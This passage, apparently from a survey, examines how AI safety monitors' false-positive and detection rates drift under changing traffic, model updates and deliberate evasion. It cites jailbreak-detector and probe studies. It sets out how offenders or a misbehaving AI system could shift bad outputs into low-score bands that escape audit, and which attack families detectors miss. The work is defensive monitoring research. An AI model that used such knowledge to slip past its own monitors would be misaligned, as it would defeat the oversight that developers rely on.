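A mistake about the detection rate causes a smaller error in the estimate. If the detection rate had fallen from 60% to 50%, the formula's estimate would be 17% too low at any of the three base rates.

Lipton and colleagues point out that their method can produce negative values for rare classes, and they set these to zero. In the bottom right cell of the table, a developer who did the same would conclude that there were no bad outputs when there were 100 a day.

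Maximum likelihood doesn't solve the problem. When the false-positive rate is 0.11% and the base rate is 0.01%, it still overestimates the base rate by a factor of 2.6, instead of 2.7. The high band contains nearly all the evidence about such rare outputs, so using the other two bands adds little.

The wrong estimate then distorts the scores. After the odds correction, the high band's score would be about 14%, but only 5.2% of its outputs are bad. This is much closer than the old score of 37.5%, but a developer with the 10% audit threshold from the earlier example would still wrongly keep auditing the whole band.

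Chance adds further error even if the false-positive rate stays at exactly 0.10%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the monitor flags about 1,060 outputs a day, with a standard deviation of about 33. The estimated number of bad outputs then has a standard error of 54, when the true number is 100. Averaging over a week reduces the relative error from 54% to about 21%. The old false-positive rate is also an estimate, and if the developer had measured it on a random sample of 100,000 good outputs, its standard error would be 0.01 percentage points, as large as the change in the example.

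A general error bound from Lipton and colleagues has the same weakness. The bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the square of a number that, even for a perfect classifier, equals the rarest class's share of the labelled data. A share of 0.1% multiplies the bound by 1,000,000, compared with 4 for two equally common classes. They therefore recommend labelling equal numbers from each class if nothing is known about the new proportions, but for a monitor, a sample of 1,000 good outputs is too small to measure the false-positive rate.

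*A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) proves that an estimator called SELSE has the smallest possible random error in large samples among a family that includes nearly all existing methods. Its advantage in experiments was greatest when unlabelled cases far outnumbered labelled ones, as they do for a monitor. But SELSE also assumes label shift, so its estimates can be wrong if the false-positive rate changes.

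A simpler option for a developer whose auditors already read the flagged outputs is to divide the number of bad outputs they find by the detection rate. If they find 60 among a day's flags and the detection rate is 60%, there were about 100 bad outputs that day. The standard error is about 13, compared with 54 for the formula, and a change in the false-positive rate doesn't affect the estimate. The method requires new labels and still relies on the old detection rate.

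### Checking that only the base rate has changed

Saerens and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether the base rate has changed. It compares how probable the new scores are under the old base rate and under the new estimate. In their experiment, it detected a change in every test set with altered proportions and gave no false alarms in ten sets without one. But the test depends on the label-shift assumption. In the running example, if the false-positive rate rose to 0.11% and the base rate stayed at 0.1%, the monitor would flag 100 more outputs a day. That increase is about 2.5 standard deviations, enough for the test to wrongly report a change in the base rate after a few days.

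Lipton and colleagues describe a check on the label-shift assumption. The developer reweights the old labelled data to match the estimated class shares, then compares the reweighted data with the new traffic. If only the base rate has changed, the two should differ only by chance. The comparison can use any features of the outputs, including the words in them.

A simple version uses the monitor's own score bands. In the example where the formula returned 0.027%, that estimate implies about 20,075 outputs a day in the middle band. If the false-positive rate rose only because some good outputs moved from the low band to the high one, the middle band would hold about 20,028. The difference of 47 is well within the daily random variation of about 140, so the developer would need around five weeks of steady traffic to notice it. Comparing the text might reveal the change sooner, but with millions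 of outputs it would also pick up many harmless changes in what people write about.

If the monitor scores new bad outputs exactly as it scores good ones, no check based on scores can find them. This is one way evasion misleads these estimators.

### Putting an interval around the estimate

*Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) treats the base rate and the classifier's error rates as unknown quantities. The developer states which values are plausible before seeing the data, and the method combines this with the audit labels and the new counts to give a range of likely base rates, which can't be negative. If the classifier barely distinguishes two classes, the method gives wide ranges for both but can still estimate their total well.

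They demonstrate the benefit on a breast-cancer data set with 100 labelled and 150 unlabelled cases. Of the unlabelled tumours, 30% were malignant. EM estimated 28%, and counting the classifier's positive predictions gave 34%. Ziegler and Czyż note that a gap of this size would matter to someone buying drugs on a large scale, who should plan around a range instead of trusting either figure.

In the running example at 1 in 10,000, suppose the developer knows that the false-positive rate is exactly 0.10% and has no prior view of the base rate. One day's traffic then gives a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 210 bad outputs per million, which includes the true value of 100. If the false-positive rate has risen to 0.11% but the developer still assumes 0.10%, the interval is about 155 to 380 and excludes the true value. Allowing for drift in the false-positive rate, with a standard deviation of 0.01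 percentage points, would give an interval of about 30 to 620, which includes the true value but is too wide to show whether the high band is worth auditing.

Ziegler and Czyż also simulated a classifier whose accuracy differed between the labelled and unlabelled data. With five classes and an accuracy of 85%, they judged the errors of all the adjusted methods "arguably tame" when the difference was at most 5 percentage points. The tolerable difference is much smaller for a monitor when only 1 in 10,000 outputs is bad, because a change of 0.01 percentage points in its false-positive rate is enough to spoil the estimate.

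### When the base rate keeps moving

The methods so far assume that the base rate changes once and then holds steady for a period. A developer can rerun them on a moving window of recent traffic, but Lipton and colleagues note that a longer window makes the estimate less noisy but more out of date. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a 30-day window cuts the random error to about 10%. If the base rate then jumped to 1 in 1,000, the 30-day estimate would rise by only 30% on the first day.

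*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) updates the estimate after every output. A single unlabelled output gives an estimate that is right on average but extremely noisy. In the running example, a flagged output would count as 1.67 and an unflagged one as −0.0017, and the average of these values over all traffic is the base rate. One of the paper's methods, Follow The History, uses the average of all past estimates. Another, online gradient descent, slightly adjusts the class weights after each output in the direction that should reduce errors.

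Wu and colleagues prove that both methods do almost as well over time as the best fixed set of weights chosen with hindsight. The gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of outputs. The proof for gradient descent assumes that the error rate is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, which they found approximately true in practice. They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with simulated shifts and on scientific papers whose mix of subjects had changed over the years. Gradient descent was the most accurate on average.

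If the base rate keeps moving, no single set of weights stays right for long, so a fixed set is a weak standard for comparison. In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) compare their methods with a standard that changes as the class shares do. They prove that their methods improve against it at the best possible rate, even without knowing in advance how much the shares will drift. The methods were often 1 to 3% more accurate than earlier ones. The paper also covers the case where labels arrive after each prediction, which is closer to the situation of a developer with a steady flow of audits.

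However, accuracy is the wrong target for a monitor. When fewer than about 1 in 600 outputs are bad, even the high band in the running example contains more good outputs than bad ones, so flagging nothing produces the fewest errors. A developer would have to change the methods so that they count a missed bad output as worse than a false alarm. The updates would also rely on the old false-positive rate, so when 1 in 10,000 outputs are bad, they would respond to a drift in that rate as readily as to a real change in misuse.

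## How well do AI monitors keep their error rates on new traffic?

In the previous section's example, a 10% rise in the false-positive rate was enough to make the estimated base rate unreliable. Researchers who tested AI monitors in 2026 often found much larger rises. In several tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled when the prompts, the tasks or the monitored model changed, even though the monitor still ranked bad cases above good ones. Most of these monitors score users' prompts instead of the AI's outputs, but their thresholds work the same way.

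### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals, and the fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how unusual the text is. They ran each detector on four open chat models. For each of the 20 detector-model pairs, they chose the threshold that 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, would exceed. They then applied that threshold to 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real users' messages, ToxicChat and WildChat. The table gives the false-positive rates on ToxicChat.

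| Detector (target 5%) | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

A threshold based on 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance. But if Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were interchangeable, the rate would rise above about 9% less than 5% of the time, and 16 of the 20 rates in the table are that high. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 pairs exceeded the 5% target.

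The calibration set's small size did not explain the false positives. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it produced fewer false positives than the threshold set on Dolly. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference. Part of the cause was that MTK and the linear probe had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so Dolly prompts got unusually low scores and the threshold was too low for prompts from other sources. This can't explain the result for windowed perplexity, which uses no such examples. Thresholds carried over better between the two collections of real prompts, though not exactly.

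If the running example's false-positive rate rose by the same factors as MTK's, 2.3 to 5.4, the monitor would raise between 2,300 and 5,400 false alarms a day instead of 999, and the auditors can read only 2,000 outputs. Tehabsim and colleagues tested only thresholds of 5% and 1%, so the factors could be larger or smaller at a threshold as strict as 0.1%.

### High AUROC with almost no detection

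Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds on ToxicChat, which brought MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. The new thresholds caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, because the old threshold had caught many attacks only by also flagging almost a quarter of harmless prompts.

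MTK almost never flagged some families of attack. On Llama-3, it caught only 1 in 500 attacks that add a suffix to a harmful request, despite an AUROC of 0.918 for that family. If every attack scored above 92% of harmless prompts and below the other 8%, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed would catch no attacks. The scores on Llama-2 were bunched in a similar way, and detection of the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

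The problem wasn't confined to MTK. At the 5% setting, 11 of the 16 pairs that used internal signals caught less than 20% of the attacks in at least one sizeable family, even though their AUROC for that family was 0.85 or more. Attacks translated into a less widely used language were often among those missed. At the 1% setting, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families.

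An average detection rate can therefore mislead a developer when the mix of attacks changes. With the new threshold on Llama-2, MTK caught 93.6% of one family of attacks and 11.4% of another. If the two were equally common, it would catch 52.5% of attacks overall. If the second family grew to 90% of attacks, the overall rate would drop to 19.6%, even if the scores within each family stayed the same. The label shift assumption excludes this kind of change because it requires the overall distribution of scores among bad outputs to stay the same.

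### Longer prompts and different tasks

Google DeepMind had a different problem with its probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that the company trained most of them without very long prompts, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. It then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words), which it made by combining harmless requests or attacks with a lot of computer code.

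| Probe | Harmless prompts flagged, short | Harmless prompts flagged, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The linear and attention probes average over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request has little effect on the score of a very long one. MultiMax uses the highest-scoring tokens, and a long prompt has more tokens that could score highly by chance. The rolling-window probe, which Google DeepMind selected for further tests, uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It works much better on long prompts but still missed 26% of attacks that built up over a conversation, even though its training data included such conversations.

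A small change in the mix of traffic can substantially raise the false-positive rate of a probe like MultiMax. If very long prompts grew from nothing to 1% of harmless traffic, its overall false-positive rate would rise from about 1.1% to 1.9%. This is covariate shift, since the long prompts are as harmless as the short ones.

The type of task can have a similar effect. The detector in *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger activates. It measures how often a large model accepts text drafted by a smaller model. A trigger lowers this acceptance rate, but the rate is also lower for summaries than for code, because there are more reasonable ways to continue a summary. A threshold set on coding tasks could therefore flag ordinary summaries. The detector still distinguished triggered summaries from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.874, so *SpecGuard*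 recommends setting a new threshold on representative traffic instead of training a new detector.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a larger failure in a detector that measures text similarity. The detector raised no alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two AI models. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. No alarms in 192 replies suggests a true rate below about 1.6%, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Because the templates and formats changed together, it is impossible to tell which was responsible.

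### Rates per step and rates per task

Monitoring an AI agent adds another source of error, because an agent takes many steps to complete a task and the monitor may score each one. If a harmless task has *n* steps and each independently has a probability *p* of a false alarm, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At a rate of 5% per step, this formula gives 40% for a ten-step task, which matches Gao's figure, and 64% for a twenty-step task. Gao also shows that the rate per task can't be calculated from the rate per step alone, because the alarms may not be independent. For a ten-step task, the rate is still 5% if one feature of the task triggers an alarm at every step or at none, but 50% if no two alarms ever occur in the same task.

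A developer who wants false alarms on at most 5% of ten-step tasks would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per step, assuming the steps are independent. A threshold set for that rate would become too loose if agents took on longer tasks, even if each step looked the same as before. At the running example's rate of 0.1% per output, a task with ten outputs has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a task with 500 has a 39% chance. As tasks got longer, an auditor who reviews whole tasks would have far more harmless tasks to read.

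Gao's experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a tool returns to an agent. The agent ran on the model Qwen2.5-7B. The monitors read the agent's activations just after it received the planted text and predicted whether the agent would carry out the instructions. The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the safe attempts.

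Gao set thresholds using safe attempts from 100 cases, then tested them on cases built from different user tasks. At the threshold meant to keep false alarms to at most 10%, the main activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%), and a monitor that combined activations with the visible text raised them in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%.

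The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 had the opposite problem. It caught none of the 38 bad cases at its 5% setting, and even at the 10% setting it caught only 4 and raised no false alarms. Its AUROC is for single attempts, while the detection counts are for whole cases.

New tools might also change error rates. At the 5% setting, a monitor that read only visible text raised two false alarms, both on tasks involving Slack, a workplace chat app. Its false alarm rate was 14% on Slack cases with a safe attempt and 2.7% on all cases with a safe attempt, but two alarms are too few to establish a difference between tools.

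The experiment covered one small model and one kind of attack, and AgentDojo provided two fewer bad cases than Gao had planned for. The false-positive rate also did not always rise. On two other benchmarks, one about recognizing high-stakes requests and the other about predicting refusals, the main activation monitors stayed within their limits. Their false-positive rates were 1.0% and 1.8% when the limit was 5%, and 2.0% and 8.7% when it was 10%.

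### New prompts and new reference examples

Many monitors are prompted language models, so a developer can change their scores by rewording the prompt. The closest test comes from selective prediction, in which a model answers only if its uncertainty score is low enough. Withholding an answer is similar to flagging a suspicious output, and giving a wrong answer is like leaving a bad output unflagged.

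Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, had Qwen3-4B answer multiple-choice science questions, using a threshold meant to keep errors to at most 10% of the answers it gave. With the original prompt template, the model answered 87% of the questions and got 7.3% of those wrong. With a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning and the same threshold, it answered 67% and got 20.3% of those wrong. Recalibrating on labelled answers from the new template cut the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. A template with more formal wording barely changed the error rate, which was 7.8% with the original threshold.

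Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to the reasoning template, which they say made the model less certain even when it was right. That would explain why it answered fewer questions, but not why more of its answers were wrong. For the error rate to rise, answers with the same uncertainty score must also have become less reliable. A developer who only counted withheld answers could not have detected this, and might even have taken the increase as a sign that the model was making fewer mistakes.

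Salem and colleagues also changed the mix of questions without changing the prompt. The calibration data contained equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials, compared with 11% of trials when the mix stayed the same. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty eliminated these failures for Qwen3-4B. Because the thresholds used the same uncertainty score that defined difficulty, they repeated the test with difficulty ratings from another model. A single threshold still failed in 31% of trials, and separate thresholds failed in 2%.

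*Available Guardrails* (2026) compares how two kinds of shift affect a system that can decline to answer. When requests outside the system's scope grew to 30% of traffic, its precision fell to 75.3% under the old policy. Reweighting the old data to match the new share raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting couldn't correct for concept shift, because the requests looked the same as before. Fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% after a 5% concept shift, but roughly halved the share of requests the system accepted.

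Some monitors depend on a set of reference examples, and changing these can improve detection of one kind of attack while worsening detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts resembling the suffix attacks it had missed, and reset the threshold to keep false positives near 5%. On Llama-3, detection of those attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the suffix attacks from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who adds examples after an incident would need to remeasure detection of every important kind of attack.

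### Updates to the monitored model

A probe is trained on the activations of one model, so if the developer updates that model, the probe's scores can change even when users send the same prompts.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and retested the probes after twelve kinds of model update. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that the model should refuse. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of tests, depending on the method. Fine-tuning, or further training, did so in 43% to 54% of tests. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests across all updates, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

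New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information the probes needed was usually still there. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and learns to convert the new activations back into the old form. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. However, Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70, and neither guarantees a usable false-positive rate.

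Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. The updates included new releases and further training of the same base model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. However, the AUROC did not change by more than 0.0058 in any test, and Duan's criteria would not have identified any probe as out of date.

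An update can have this effect if it raises every score by roughly the same amount, which preserves the ranking but pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. In the running example, a 15-fold increase would produce about 15,000 false alarms a day. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first of two rounds of tests. The rounds differed in input format as well as kind of update, so the results don't show which kinds of update are riskiest.

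Shire and Kim's best repair was to run the harmless prompts that had set the original threshold through the new model and choose a new threshold from the resulting scores. This required no new labels and, in the first round, returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Converting the activations, as Duan had done, preserved the AUROC but was less reliable for thresholds. With one of the two conversion methods they tried, the false-positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests.

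Resetting the threshold using stored prompts corrects for a change in the model, but not for a simultaneous change in what users send. The developer also still doesn't know the new detection rate, and can measure it only with examples already known to be harmful.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining safety classifiers after every update. The paper simulated updates by adding increasing amounts of artificial drift to embeddings, the numerical representations of text that the classifiers read. Calibration error rose from 6.1% to 26.9%, and at the highest level of drift only 36% of high-confidence predictions were correct. A new threshold can't fix a classifier that can no longer tell good from bad. But Duan's results suggest that real fine-tuning usually preserves the information needed to tell them apart, so full retraining may be unnecessary.

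### Refusal rates in production

In Anthropic's published results from live traffic, the error rate moved in the opposite direction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two of these systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. On production traffic, they refused 0.073% and 0.038%. A third system refused 0.036%, but a first-stage classifier filtered which conversations reached its second stage, so a rate below the second stage's 0.1% target is less surprising. Some refusals were presumably correct, so the false-positive rates may have been slightly lower than these figures.

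The choice of calibration data may help explain the difference from Tehabsim and colleagues' results. Dolly's curated prompts are tidier than real users' messages, so thresholds based on them were too low. WildChat may contain more suspicious-looking requests than Anthropic's own traffic, which would make thresholds based on it too high. A threshold that is too high saves work but misses attacks. If Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of production traffic, it could have lowered the thresholds of the first two systems and caught more attacks.

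Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A probe scored every conversation and sent about 5.5% to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A single figure for the month can't show whether the rate changed during it. The refusal rate could rise if more scientists began using the service, because in an earlier test, a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

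Refusal counts don't measure how many harmful requests got through. To test for such misses, Anthropic had people try to defeat the final system, and they found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Their success rate measures how well the system resists deliberate attacks, not what share of harmful requests it misses in ordinary traffic.

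## What changes when someone is trying not to be flagged?

The prompts, tasks and model updates in the previous section changed monitors' scores by accident, but in adversarial drift, people who want harmful outputs, or an AI system that is misbehaving, deliberately change their behavior to get lower scores. How they change depends on the threshold, because anyone already scoring below it has no reason to adapt. The drift is concentrated among bad outputs, since ordinary users have nothing to hide, and it moves those outputs to scores so low that nobody audits them.

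### Evasion in the running example

Suppose the base rate stays at 1 in 1,000, but offenders adapt until only 10% of bad outputs score in the high band, 30% in the middle and 60% in the low. Good outputs score as before.

| Score band | Good outputs | Bad outputs before | Bad outputs after | True probability after | Score after the odds correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 999 | 600 | 100 | 9.1% | 9.0% |
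| Middle | 19,980 | 300 | 300 | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| Low | 978,021 | 100 | 600 | 0.061% | 0.0017% |

The monitor now flags 1,099 outputs a day instead of 1,599 because its detection rate has fallen from 60% to 10%. A developer who assumes label shift would wrongly attribute the drop in flags to a lower base rate. The label-shift formula gives a base rate of (0.1099% − 0.1%) ÷ 59.9%, or 0.017%, which is about a sixth of the actual rate, which has not changed. Maximum likelihood gives almost the same estimate, 0.018%.

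Audits of flagged outputs would not expose the mistake. Auditors would find 100 bad outputs a day, and dividing that by the old detection rate of 60% also gives a base rate of 0.017%. The corrected score for the high band would be nearly right, at 9.0% against a true 9.1%, so the correction would seem to have worked. But the corrected score for the low band would correspond to about 17 bad outputs a day when the band actually contains 600, making it about 36 times too low.

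The middle band's count is a clue that the base rate has not really fallen to 0.017%. If it had, the band would hold about 20,046 outputs a day, and it holds 20,280. The difference is larger than the daily random variation of about 140, so it would stand out within a few days. But if the bad outputs had split 10%, 7% and 83% between the bands, the counts would almost exactly match those from a real sixfold fall.

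### Why recalibration can't restore detection

Even if the developer somehow learned the true probabilities and recalibrated perfectly, the AUROC would stay at 0.69, down from 0.945 before the evasion. Outputs with the same score would still get the same probability, so the 600 bad outputs in the low band would remain mixed with 978,021 good ones. If auditors read the 2,000 most suspicious outputs each day, they would find about 113 bad ones, compared with 606 before the evasion. To find 600, they would have to read about 348,000 outputs.

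Correct probabilities still help the manager decide what to audit. If the harm from one bad output equals the cost of 2,000 audits, an audit is worthwhile when the probability of a bad output is above 0.05%. The low band should therefore be audited, since its true probability is 0.061%, though its old score of 0.01% would have ruled that out. The manager would also know that most bad outputs are now unflagged. But to catch a larger share of bad outputs without reading far more outputs, the developer needs a monitor that uses different evidence.

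### Adversarial classification

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied this problem in spam filtering in *Adversarial Classification*. They noted that existing methods for handling data that changes did not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". They modelled a game in which a spammer alters a message only if the gain from getting it through outweighs the drawbacks of altering it. For example, a spammer won't change an advertisement so much that it no longer sells the product.

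In their model, the spammer can't alter other people's mail, so the share of spam and the appearance of legitimate messages stay the same, and only the appearance of spam changes. Under label shift, by contrast, only the share of spam changes.

A standard filter tested on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list missed 94 of the spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. When a simulated spammer responded optimally to the filter, it missed all 481 spam messages and still blocked 2 legitimate ones, so an operator who tracked only false positives would not have noticed the change.

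Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's changes. For each message it receives, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that one. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. Under different limits on what the spammer could change, the standard filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

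These results are optimistic, because each side knew the other's costs and the spammer assumed the filter was still the standard one. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds in one scenario, it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Each retrained filter recognized the previous round's disguises, so the spammer dropped them. The disguises then disappeared from the training data and worked again on the next filter.

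### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) considers a decision-maker who publishes a rule knowing that people will adapt to it. Its opening example is a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could buy more books.

The school can allow for families buying books to get in by raising the cutoff. Suppose 100 books would be the best cutoff if nobody did this, and a place at the school is worth the price of 20 books to every family. The school should then require 120. Families that already own more than 100 will buy any they still need, and families with fewer will find it too expensive.

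Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm of this kind gets as close as desired to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of a change is a value for the new state minus a value for the old one, or zero if the result is negative. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes finding the best rule as computationally intractable.

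They also tested their algorithm on 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from the Brazilian social network Apontador, and simulated how the spammers would adapt. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers adapted only a little and the algorithm had somewhat wrong information about how hard it was for them to adapt.

Lowering a monitor's threshold is like raising the school's cutoff: bad outputs still get flagged after offenders have adapted. It works less well than it does for the school because families that deserve a place buy the extra books, while ordinary AI users do nothing to lower their scores, so more of their outputs get flagged. If the developer in the running example flagged the middle band too, the monitor would flag 21,379 outputs a day, of which only 400 would be bad. Offenders could then adapt to the new threshold.

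### When does retraining settle down?

Developers usually respond to drift by retraining on recent data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which retraining settles on a stable model, even though each new model changes the data. The theory covers any prediction that influences what it predicts, including strategic classification.

"Performative Prediction" calls a model performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss (a measure of error) on the data that results from deploying the first. Retraining a stable model on that data gives back the same model. Its predictions are calibrated for what happens after people react to them, which is what a developer wants from a monitor's scores.

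Repeated retraining is certain to converge to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it is bowl-shaped as a function of the model's parameters, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere.
- The loss is smooth, so its slope changes by at most β when either the parameters or the data change by one unit.
- People's reactions are limited. When the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε, where ε is smaller than γ/β.

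Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For example, with γ = 1, β = 2 and ε = 0.25, the distance at least halves each round, so ten rounds reduce it by a factor of at least 1,000.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions doesn't hold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, notes that even when they all hold, retraining fully converges only after infinitely many rounds, so in practice developers stop once the updates are small enough.

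In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an event never happens if the model gives it a probability of at least one half, and always happens otherwise. Retraining then makes the model's prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen in the running example. Suppose the developer is willing to run up to 100 audits to catch one bad output, so it audits any band where more than 1% of outputs are bad. That includes the middle band, where 1.5% are bad. If offenders leave the band once audits begin, the developer finds nothing there and stops auditing it, and the offenders can return.

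In a simulation of credit scoring with data on 18,357 people, retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. The theory guaranteed convergence for only one of the reaction strengths tested, so retraining can also work where convergence isn't guaranteed. When data is limited, the number of new cases needed per round for the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features, so 2,000 audits a day would be far too few for a monitor that reads text.

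A stable model can also be a poor one. If offenders in the running example had no reason to change their behavior again, the recalibrated scores of 9.1%, 1.5% and 0.061% would stay correct indefinitely, but the monitor would keep missing 90% of bad outputs. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model is close to the best possible one when the loss is strongly convex and people react weakly to the model, but an offender with a lot to gain may react strongly.

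Retraining works better if developers keep their old data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. It also converged faster in the paper's tests. For a monitor, this would mean keeping examples of old attacks in the training set after they have disappeared from traffic. Doing so might also have helped the spam filter that repeatedly lost the ability to detect old disguises.

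### Secrecy and randomness

A developer can keep the threshold secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that "secrecy is not a robust solution". Information leaks, and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Secrecy can also backfire. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who must estimate an unpublished rule from samples. According to a summary in Geary and Gouk's *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), hiding the rule considerably reduces accuracy under certain assumptions. In the school example, a family that deserved a place might guess the cutoff wrongly and buy too few books. This problem matters less for a monitor, because ordinary users aren't trying to reach a particular score.

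Random choices can still help when offenders know the policy. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model an attacker who is rewarded for each attack and penalized if it is detected, and a defender who weighs detections against false alarms. They find that in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone, the defender must choose the threshold at random.

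The thresholds apply to the attacker's reward, and the chance of detection rises with that reward. Suppose three kinds of attack are worth 1, 2 and 4 to the attacker, and the penalty for detection is 10. To make the attacker indifferent between them, the defender has to detect the second kind 10 percentage points more often than the first, and the third 20 points more often than the second. The attacker's best response is to imitate only the most rewarding forms of normal behaviour.

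In the running example, auditors who have read the 1,099 flagged outputs have time for 901 more. If they choose these at random from the middle band, each output there has a 4.4% chance of an audit. By the logic of Dritsoula and colleagues' model, this would deter an offender only if their loss from being detected were more than about 23 times their gain from a bad output. Random selection leaves no part of the band completely safe for offenders, but with so few audits it deters only those who would lose a lot if caught.

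Developers can also choose at random between monitors. Geary and Gouk study a decision-maker who draws a new classifier from a set for every case. The best random mixture is never less accurate than the best single classifier, because a mixture can put all its weight on one. It is strictly more accurate if two classifiers are equally good but imperfect and nobody can adapt fully to both at once. The second monitor therefore has to differ enough from the first that offenders who lower their scores on one don't automatically lower them on the other.

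Suppose the developer adds a second monitor with the original error rates, and the offenders have adapted only to the first. If each output goes to one of the two at random, the monitors flag 350 bad outputs and 999 good ones a day, which the auditors can handle. If every output goes to both and either can flag it, they catch about 640 bad outputs a day, assuming their errors are independent. But they also raise almost 2,000 false alarms, so the total far exceeds the auditors' capacity. The offenders would eventually respond to the second monitor too, and the gain would shrink if they found changes that worked on both.

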